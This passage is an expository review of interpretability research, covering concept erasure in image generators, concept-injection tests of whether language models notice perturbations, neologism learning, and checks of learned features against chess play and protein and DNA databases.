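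Seo and colleagues showed, in a test of their own erasure method, that a removal score can mislead on its own. The method adds noise to the model's weights and trains an extra module to compensate, so that nobody can undo the erasure by deleting the module. When they added far too much noise, a face detector recognised none of the 50 removed celebrities, which is a perfect removal score, but it also recognised only 0.04% of the others.

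### What the side effects reveal

An edit is good evidence for a real category if it removes the target, leaves similar things intact, and fits the surrounding scene. The church doors meet this standard better than most erased concepts do, because their appearance depended on the surroundings in ways no one had specified.

If removing one category harms another, this is often a sign of entanglement, meaning that the model uses some of the same directions or weights for both. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), removing one category mainly harmed related categories, as one would expect if they share parts of their representation. But it also harmed "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "oboe" when neither had an obvious connection to the removed category. These exceptions may reveal a visual link that nobody has described, or they could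 be accidents of the method.

Comparing methods on the same model helps show whether the harm comes from the method or from how the model represents the categories. When Seo and colleagues removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face detector's recognition of 100 others fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%. With a version of ESD that retrains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, it fell to 10.4%. Since both methods edited the same model, its representation of celebrities can't have made most of the harm from ESD unavoidable. Harm from a single method therefore gives at most an upper limit on how entangled the categories are. A gentler method can show that two categories are separable, although Seo and colleagues' extra module has its own trained weights and may do some of the separating itself.

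General tests of quality can miss this harm. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), which uses autoencoder features to decide what to erase, reports that this version of ESD largely preserves other concepts. In Seo and colleagues' test, the edited model's FID on ordinary captioned scenes was 14.4, close to the original model's 14.0. The extent of the damage was visible only in the closely related category, other celebrities.

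The horse-to-motorcycle switch also shows why harm to other categories is hard to interpret. Plain reflection and MidSteer switched horses equally well, but reflection changed images of cows much more (an FID of 42.7 against 23.9), so much of the harm to cows came from the method. MidSteer changed images of legislators more than images of cows (27.2 against 23.9), which is unlikely to mean that the model associates horses with legislators. FID may be higher for some kinds of picture than for others, so experimenters should compare each category's score with its own score after a random edit of similar size.

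A model's failure to draw something after an edit is also weak evidence that the concept is gone. *TRACE* (2025) defines a model as knowing a concept if adding the concept's word to the prompt significantly changes the images. It defines complete erasure as leaving no distinguishable representation of the concept anywhere in the generation process. Most tests check only the response to the word, but erased concepts often remain in the model, and indirect prompts can sometimes bring them back. The first definition also excludes unnamed concepts, because there is no word to add to the prompt.

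### Finding a category and knowing where to edit it

It seems natural to find where a category is stored and edit the model there. Bau, Liu and colleagues tested this on a church generator that sometimes drew watermarks, apparently copied from stock photographs. They marked the text in ten images and found the 60 units whose activity matched it most closely. They then generated 1,000 images with each version of the model and counted the watermarks:

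| Edit | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 best-matching units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 best-matching units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Switching off all 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rank-one update hardly changed them. So switching off the units that best located the watermarks was not the best way to remove them.

One reason is that a unit can be active near a watermark without helping to produce it. Another is that a unit that helps produce watermarks may also help produce stonework, so switching it off harms both. The rank-one update can change the layer's response to a combination of many units while leaving each unit available for other uses.

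The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where the model stores a concept, is just as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues removed styles and objects by editing a layer that every prompt passes through on its way to the generator. They left the generator's later layers unchanged, and those layers may still be able to produce everything that the edit removed. The edit broke the connection between word and picture at one point, but the model may store the picture's content elsewhere.

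Kumar and colleagues' comparison of two older methods gives some further evidence that a failure to remove a concept may be due to the method used. LOCOEDIT looks for the layers most relevant to a concept and edits only those, while UCE edits layers throughout the network. UCE had a higher success rate at removing objects from SD3.5 (84% against 38%), but LOCOEDIT did better on Infinity-2B (86% against 72%). Kumar and colleagues had to change LOCOEDIT's search to make it work on SD3.5, which may have hurt its results on that model. If an experimenter switches off the units that respond most to a strange visual quality and fails to remove it, the model may still represent that quality, and a different edit in the same layer may remove it.

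## Whether a model can recognise what was injected

Researchers have also tried asking a perturbed language model what was done to it. In concept injection, an experimenter adds the vector for a known word to the residual stream and asks whether the model notices anything and, if so, what. "Notices" here means only that the model answers yes. If the answers were reliable, researchers could inject an unexplained direction and ask the model to describe it. But the answers would have to depend on the direction rather than on a tendency to answer yes or a word the model often gives by default, such as "apple" for Qwen.

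### Reports of injected words

Lindsey (2026) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

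A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. The order matters because steering makes a model more likely to mention the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually denied weaker injections, while stronger ones took over the response. For example, injecting "poetry" produced "I find poetry as a living breath". The same vectors didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward yes in this model.

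Random vectors had much less effect. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. Its answers, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

### A bias toward yes in a smaller model

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that yes-or-no answers can be misleading. They injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. When shifts toward "yes" were counted as detections, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at its first layer. But the same injections shifted its answers to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" about as far, by 3.22 logits, compared with 3.19 for the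 question about the thought. Before the injections, the model favoured "no" on that question by 3.96 logits, so on average it would still have answered "no".

Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model couldn't reliably get right just by tending to say yes. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both results depended on injecting at an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance at late layers. So Llama's state affects its answers about where an injection happened, but the experiment didn't test whether the injected vector had to represent a concept.

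### Random directions in a location test

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can tell if a vector was injected, and where. Their prompt lists ten tokens, labelled 0 to 9. They add a vector at one token or leave all ten alone, and the model has to answer with the label of the altered token or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on text it has already written.

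For the control, they replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and strength. They used 600 directions in each model and injected each one at each of the ten positions in 30 prompts, for 180,000 trials per model.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors placed correctly | 48.34% | 71.63% | 84.16% |
| Random directions placed correctly | 0.84% | 6.71% | 0.00% |
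| Any position named, random direction injected | 3.37% | 24.90% | 4.59% |
| Any position named, nothing injected | 3.33% | 30.00% | 6.67% |

A model that always guessed one of the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was lower for random directions because the models usually answered "none", which counted as wrong. With these directions, the models named a position about as often as with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of an injection, not merely to its presence.

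The random directions did, however, influence all three models' answers, though this was rarely enough to produce a correct report. Each position received the injection equally often, so if the answers had been unrelated to the injection, a tenth of the named positions would have been right. When Qwen named a position, it was right about 25% of the time, and LLaMA was right about 27% of the time. Gemma named a position about 8,300 times and was almost never right, whereas chance would have given about 830 correct answers.

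The comparison was also biased towards the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best results for concept vectors, then searched each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 words whose vectors the model located most accurately. They tested on 100 of these words but didn't filter the random directions, and unfiltered words would presumably have done worse.

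The random directions were also isotropic. Mixtures of real states would be a stricter control, because they would test whether the models respond to single concepts or to any familiar kind of change.

In a separate control, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word itself, without injecting anything. The models picked out that position only 1 to 11% of the time, so they probably weren't finding injections just by spotting a word that didn't belong in the list.

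The internal analysis suggests why size alone isn't enough. Zou and colleagues found a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that influence whether the model reports any position. Words that a model located well changed the inputs to these heads only slightly more than other words did (1.08 to 1.22 times as much), but the changes aligned better with what the heads read (1.20 to 1.80 times). A random direction may therefore have little effect on these heads even if it is large. They leave testing how the heads respond to other kinds of perturbation to future work.

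### Models that do locate noise

In other experiments, models could locate perturbations that had no meaning. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them. They either added random numbers to the activations or set randomly chosen activations to zero (dropout). All eight models could identify the disturbed sentence with about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%. When the disturbance was moderate, they still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

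*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* includes the most direct comparison of concept vectors with random directions. In its test, the base model of OLMo 3 32B had to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. With injections at layer 6, the model's reported accuracy was 42.8% for concept vectors and 32.6% for random directions, compared with 11.1% by chance.

With injections at the first layer, the model located an average of 89.6% of concept vectors and random directions combined. Half of the trials used random directions, so the model must have located at least 79% of those, even if it located every concept vector.

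In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a result closer to that of Zou and colleagues. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed it, and then asked the model about it. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Injecting random noise of the same length barely changed the answer.

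| | Question | Concept vectors | Random vectors or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Is there a thought, and what is it? | About 20% reported and correctly named | 9% reported, using longer vectors |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Was there an injection earlier? | 39.9% "yes" | Almost no effect |
| Zou and colleagues | Which of ten tokens, or none? | 48–84% | 0–7% |
| *A Closer Look*, layer 6 | Which of nine sentences? | 42.8% | 32.6% |
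| Fornasiere and colleagues | Which of two sentences? | Not tested | About 80–100% |

The form of the question probably explains part of the disagreement. If a model has to choose a sentence, even a weak trace of the injection can affect the choice, but a model that can answer "none" will do so unless the trace is strong. The last two experiments in the table also altered every word of a sentence, while Zou and colleagues altered a single token.

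This can't be the whole explanation, because Fornasiere and colleagues also showed models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Models answered yes at most 12.6% of the time without a perturbation, but most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time with the strongest noise. This noise differed at every token and affected every layer, whereas Zou and colleagues added one fixed vector at one layer. Zou and colleagues also prompted the model to look for a "concept vector", which random noise is not. Repeating their test without the "none" option, and with a prompt about any disturbance, would show how much each difference matters.

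Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of the text they are reading, and concluded that models succeed at these tasks by detecting anomalies in general. Zou and colleagues regard their own random control as evidence against that view. Both results would make sense if models detect many kinds of anomaly but detect some directions much more readily than others.

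### Information that a model has but doesn't report

A model's internal state can encode the location of an injection before the model has learned to report it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* trained a linear probe to identify which sentence had been altered from OLMo's state just before the model answered. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

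An untrained network already contains usable information about the location, so a model can answer correctly about location without any wider ability to inspect its internal states. A wrong answer is equally weak evidence that the information is missing. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues decoded Qwen's intermediate layers as if they were its output, they found strong signs of "yes" near layer 60 of 64. These signs then faded, so the model often answered "no".

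When in training a model acquires this ability depends on the task. OLMo could choose which sentence had received an injection before any training as an assistant, but it could reliably say whether there had been an injection only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Unlike choosing between sentences, yes-or-no detection requires the model to reliably answer "no" when nothing was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

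Macar and colleagues also traced detection to different parts of the network than Zou and colleagues did. Macar's group found that no single attention head mattered much, and attributed most of the effect to the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The location test may depend more on attention because information about one of ten tokens has to reach the end of the prompt.

### Where the names come from

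Macar and colleagues injected vectors for 500 words into the finished version of Gemma-3-27B. The model reported an injected thought in 38.2% of trials on average and never reported one without an injection. Detecting a thought and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms. When the researchers switched off up to 200 features that normally promote the answer "no", detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In tests where they made the model begin its answer with "Yes", switching off these features reduced how often it named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

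Lederman and Mahowald found the same separation between detecting and naming in Qwen's answers. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen's detection rate was 53.9% at the best layer, but it named no more than 13.9% of injections correctly at any layer. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at a later layer. The correct name therefore seems to come partly from the injection continuing to push Qwen toward the word as it answers.

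Timing supports this account. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the response. Correct names came later, after an average of up to 43 words, depending on the layer. The wrong names also tended to be more concrete, pleasant and common than the injected concepts. Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word", which may explain why "apple" was its most common wrong answer. Its yes answers were not fully reliable either, since at one of the better settings, 29% of its responses under injection stated that it felt as though it had hands.

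Models do better when they choose the injected concept from a list, but the problem remains. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen nine concepts to choose from. With one of their prompts, the answer read from an intermediate layer was "programming" 99.9% of the time when they had injected that concept, but it was never "cats" or "bread" when they had injected those. Lederman and Mahowald object that this kind of test doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed toward its name.

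The model could therefore give the correct name because of steering, or a wrong name because it guessed. If the concept has no name, there is no correct word to steer the model toward, but it could still give a fluent answer that nobody could check against a known word.

### Injecting a direction that has no label

The concept vectors in these experiments came from words or from sentences written to express a chosen idea. If a model responds to them more than to noise, that could be because they are tied to words, or because they resemble ordinary differences between the model's internal states. A vector for an unnamed concept would have only the second property, so we can't predict from the existing comparisons how a model would respond to one.

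Some evidence suggests that a direction doesn't need to match a single word for a model to detect it. Lindsey found that reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, were about as noticeable at strength 4 as the originals. Macar and colleagues removed the main component that distinguished easily detected words from others, then found the three directions in which the easily detected words varied most. Injecting any of these directions, forward or backward, triggered detection. But the directions were still combinations of word vectors, and the researchers could describe them. For example, one ran from casual to formal.

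A more useful experiment would inject directions that are active on real data but have no label, which sparse autoencoders could supply. Good candidates would be features that respond to many differently worded passages, reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, and are easier to predict from examples than from any written description. The experimenter would compare them with clearly labelled features, isotropic directions, and mixtures of real states. All the vectors should have the same length. The experimenter should choose the injection layer and strength on a separate set and keep every vector regardless of its result.

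In the first task, the model could try to locate the injection, both with and without "none" as an option. In the second, instead of naming the injected concept, the model would see two groups of passages, one that activates the injected feature and one that activates a different feature, and choose the group that matches the injection. Guessing would be right half the time, and a habit of answering "apple" would not help. Because the injection might just make the model favour similar passages, the experimenter should also ask an unrelated question about the same groups, such as which was written first, and check whether the injection shifts that answer too.

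If a model matched unlabelled features as well as labelled ones, it could tell unnamed directions apart, and its reports would not depend on having a word for them. If it succeeded only with labelled features, the unlabelled ones might still be concepts, since Gemma also failed to report some ordinary words. It missed 63 of the 500 words, including "silk" and "mirrors", in all 100 trials of each. In one of the "mirrors" trials, it denied detecting a thought and then discussed the limits of self-perception.

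## Naming an unnamed concept and checking it outside the model

A model can't name an injected direction if no name for it exists, but people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so models have some concepts that people lack, and even familiar labels fit only loosely. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways.

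An obvious objection is that a description in several words may be enough. The paper concedes that one may be possible for any concept, though perhaps long and cumbersome. But it argues that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time, and that short words combine easily, as in "houseboat". This defends new words as convenient rather than necessary, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Models could still have unnamed concepts, but the argument can't show that any particular model has one, because it assumes that human and machine concepts differ.

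### Teaching a model one new word

Their method, neologism learning, has four steps:

1. Freeze all the model's weights.
2. Add one word to the vocabulary, starting from the embedding of an unrelated word or from random numbers.
3. Collect questions and add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Pair each question with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
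4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the answers that show the concept.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, use a loss that amounts to

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_c)$$

where Δ_c is how much training has raised the log-probability of the answer that shows the concept, Δ_r is the same for the other answer, σ again squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 1.39. If Δ_c rises to 5 and Δ_r falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. The second term stops the embedding from succeeding merely by making the unwanted answer less likely.

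Textual inversion, introduced in 2022, is an earlier version of this idea for image generators. It keeps the generator frozen and searches for an embedding for one new word that lets the generator reproduce a few pictures of an object or style. The user can then put that word into other prompts. Unlike "crungus", which people found by chance, these words are deliberately trained to produce their effects.

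In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven kinds of answer in the language model Gemma-3-4B. They used 2,100 examples for each word and tested it on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers each word closed. Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers 1.2, so closing 98% of that gap means averaging about 2 sentences.

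| Kind of answer | New word | Model's long definition | Model's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

### The model's own definitions

The last two columns come from asking Gemma what each new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's reply was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To get the long definitions, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions and used a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to condense the replies into one instruction. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition and measured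 the answers again. This tests a definition better than judging whether it sounds right, because a definition that misses the concept should have less effect.

However, this isn't a clean test of what Gemma can report about itself, because Gemini may have responded to the style of Gemma's replies as well as their content. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", a word Gemma used more often in its replies.

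A high score also doesn't prove that a definition matches the concept. The training answers for "wrong" contained factual errors, but the long definition specified random words, strings of characters and refusals. It scored 127%, probably because the model judging the answers rated nonsense as more wrong than factual errors.

The synonyms seem to depend partly on the embedding each word started with. Four of the seven words started with the embedding of "single". For one of these, trained on wrong answers, Gemma's synonyms included "small", "tiny" and "little". For another, trained to use "like", they included "solitary", "lone" and "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training may therefore have left much of the original vector in place. Training each word from several starting embeddings and keeping only the synonyms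 that recur would reduce this problem.

In an informal experiment, Gemma described a word for single-sentence answers as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for models but seems unrelated to the concept to people. However, a person might also take "a lack answer" to mean an answer with things missing, so the connection may not be exclusive to models. Another synonym Gemma suggested, "record", left its average at 42.8, so not every odd word shortens answers. Testing ordinary words that Gemma hadn't suggested would show how unusual "lack" is.

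### What a trainable word proves

These experiments show that one vector can produce a chosen effect on new questions, so it hasn't just memorised its training examples, but they don't show that the effect corresponds to a concept the model already had. Someone could write training answers that are short, flattering and full of the word "like", and one embedding could probably learn to produce all three traits. Its effect would be consistent but would mix several factors, as with the direction that made shapes both larger and bluer.

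The researchers also knew what they wanted before training, and had generated most of the example answers with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". When Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the method in Mistral 7B, they compared the new words with the instructions used to generate the training answers. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When a description already exists, it can work about as well as a new word, or better.

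A real word should also work in sentences unlike those used to teach it. Five of Gemma's words averaged 101% in the sentence used for training, but 75% across reworded requests and 52% when a prompt combined two of them. Training on sixteen sentence patterns raised the averages to 96% for reworded requests and 76% for pairs. Some of the trained embeddings were unusually long, which might have taken the model off its data manifold. With a penalty on length, single words worked slightly better (105%), so their effect doesn't depend on an abnormally long vector, but pairs fell back to 54%.

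The words also seemed to work when negated, as in "not ~short", and those trained on one sentence scored 76%. This result is hard to interpret because Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues scored negated words by subtracting the concept's score from 100%, so a word that Gemma ignored would have scored 100%.

Two experiments came closer to teaching one of the model's own concepts. In one, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word on the best and worst of them. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scoring when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. The word clearly captures some of what Gemma scores highly, but a comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show whether it captures anything more.

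In the other, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. People can describe this property but can't easily see it in a text. The new word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. However, a word for short answers, trained alongside it, produced probable answers even more often, 72.2% of the time. Much of what the "probable" word encodes may therefore be brevity.

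They argue that it isn't only brevity, because only 4% of answers to requests for both "probable" and "numerical" were short. These answers were also probable more often than answers to "numerical" alone (24.4% against 10.2%). But fewer of them met the requirement for numbers (76.7% against 96.9%), so dropping numbers might explain part of the gain.

To test an unlabelled feature this way, a researcher could train a word on passages that strongly activate the feature, then check whether the word works in new sentences. For comparison, the researcher could also train words on random groups of passages and on artificial mixtures, to see how well a word can work without a concept behind it.

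### Teaching people by example

People can learn a concept from examples without hearing a name for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with chess grandmasters. AlphaZero plays games and doesn't generate images or text, so the results don't apply directly to generative models, but the same test design could work for them.

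AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded its internal states along continuations it preferred and others it rejected. They searched for a sparse vector (one with few non-zero entries) along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because such disagreements probably reflect something learned late in training.

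Fewer than 2% of the resulting vectors passed both the teachability and novelty filters. The teachability filter used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. Before training, the student had to choose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. After training on some examples, it had to improve on unseen ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept a vector only if Schut and colleagues could consistently rebuild it better from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

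In a control experiment, students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But the students trained on the concept's examples also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of their advantage may be that those examples are better for learning chess in general.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

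| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain than the reported error implies.

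One concept involved provoking a small weakness so that an unusual sacrifice would work later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to draw out a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it immediately. The pawn's move exposed the enemy king, so White could safely give up the queen. The grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying this concept and 2 of 4 afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

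The main weakness is that no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged all four to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible. An experiment on an image generator could include the missing comparison. One group would study photographs that activate an unlabelled feature, another would study photographs that score highly along a random direction, and each would then try to pick out new examples. This would suit the CLIP features that people could see clearly but struggled to label.

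### Checking features against biology

Biologists have large databases describing what parts of proteins and genomes do, so they can check a feature against records made independently of the model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 is a protein language model trained to fill in missing ones. It was trained only on amino acid sequences, so any match between its features and the databases has to come from patterns in those sequences.

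Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2 and compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot. They scored each match by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where precision P is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall R would normally be the share of annotated positions where the feature is active, but this penalises very specific features. One feature was active at just two positions in each of 45 long regions of the same type. Its precision was 1 and its recall was 0.011, which gives an F₁ of 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F₁ to 1.

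A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on one set of proteins and again on a second set, which guards against chance matches among the 10,240 features in each layer. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched, compared with up to 46 neurons. Much of this difference arises because a layer has only 320 neurons. As shares, about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matched. But the features also covered more kinds of annotation, 143 compared with 15 for neurons.

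When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, no features matched these biological annotations, though hundreds still responded to individual amino acids. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that features in random networks mostly track single tokens. The more complex biological features must therefore depend on what the model learned.

One feature responds to a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou checked this apparent mistake in another database, InterPro, and found that the protein did contain a Nudix motif but was missing the label in Swiss-Prot. For another feature, they proposed new binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, but these predictions still need testing.

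For some features, the effects of steering also matched the patterns that normally activate them. Three features respond to the amino acid glycine when it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. When Simon and Zou strengthened these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened.

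A missing Nudix label involves a concept that is already known. Unnamed concepts would be among the features that match no label. In InterPLM, fewer than 20% of features match a Swiss-Prot label, but many of the rest may correspond to known biology that one database leaves out. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, therefore check more than twenty sources and test whether the places where a feature is active share a physical structure. Even many databases may not be enough, because biologists have catalogued only part of what exists. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short motifs in complex organisms contained only about 350 entries in 2025.

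Written descriptions of unmatched features are a weak substitute. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features, and the descriptions predicted activity on new proteins fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.72. But *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent description can be false, for instance if it mentions a pattern at one end of a protein when the feature is also active at the other. To address this, the paper proposes turning each label into a prediction that could fail.

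*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that 41 to 55% of features in models of single cells had no annotation. At least 95% of these belonged to the same groups of co-active features as annotated ones. However, the 6 to 12 groups covered nearly all features, so belonging to one is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. The paper concludes that most unlabelled features probably aren't noise, but that nobody has shown them to be biologically meaningful.

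Laboratory measurements are a stricter test of a feature than annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments in which biologists mutate a protein and measure how well it still works. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions, but these features already matched known annotations. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identified previously uncharacterised amino acids that might stabilise small antibodies, a prediction that a laboratory could test. No published experiment seems to have confirmed yet a concept that researchers first found as an unlabelled feature.

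### A feature for viral DNA

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a generative model of DNA trained on 9 trillion base pairs. One of its autoencoder features is active on prophages, which are viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The feature is also active in some unannotated regions that contain genes typical of prophages.

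Evo 2's "prophage" feature also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune system, and to scrambled versions of them. The developers take this as evidence that Evo 2 associates the storage sites with viruses and hasn't just memorised viral sequences. This response also means that "prophage" is only an approximate name for what the feature detects.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal states and about 0.79 for the best conventional program. This is a good result for a single direction found without labels, but worse than the original examples would lead a reader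 to expect.

The same study shows that activity outside the known annotations isn't necessarily a discovery. Several DNA models, including Evo 2, together flagged 305 regions that the reference data didn't list as prophages. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 22 likely to be viral and 92 possibly viral. Most of the others had only weak viral signals or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA.

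### Which check exposes an artefact

Training a word, teaching people and consulting outside data would respond differently to a direction that only appears to encode a concept:

| What the direction produces | Trained word | People learning from its outputs | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same damage every time | Can work | Can learn to spot the damage | No match |
| A fallback output | Can work | Can learn to spot the fallback | A match only if the fallback itself is common |
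| A mixture of unrelated factors | Can work | Can learn the mixture | Examples exist, but no more often than by chance |
| A quirk of the training data, such as a watermark | Can work | Can learn the quirk | No match in data from an independent source |

A trained word is the least informative test, because a researcher can train one to produce garbled text as easily as flattery. Human learning is a stronger test of consistency, since people can't learn to recognise a pattern that isn't there, but they can still learn an artefact. The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, so picking up a pattern in AlphaZero's play that had no value in chess would also have counted as learning. Having the grandmasters try the new ideas against an independent opponent would have tested whether those ideas worked in chess.

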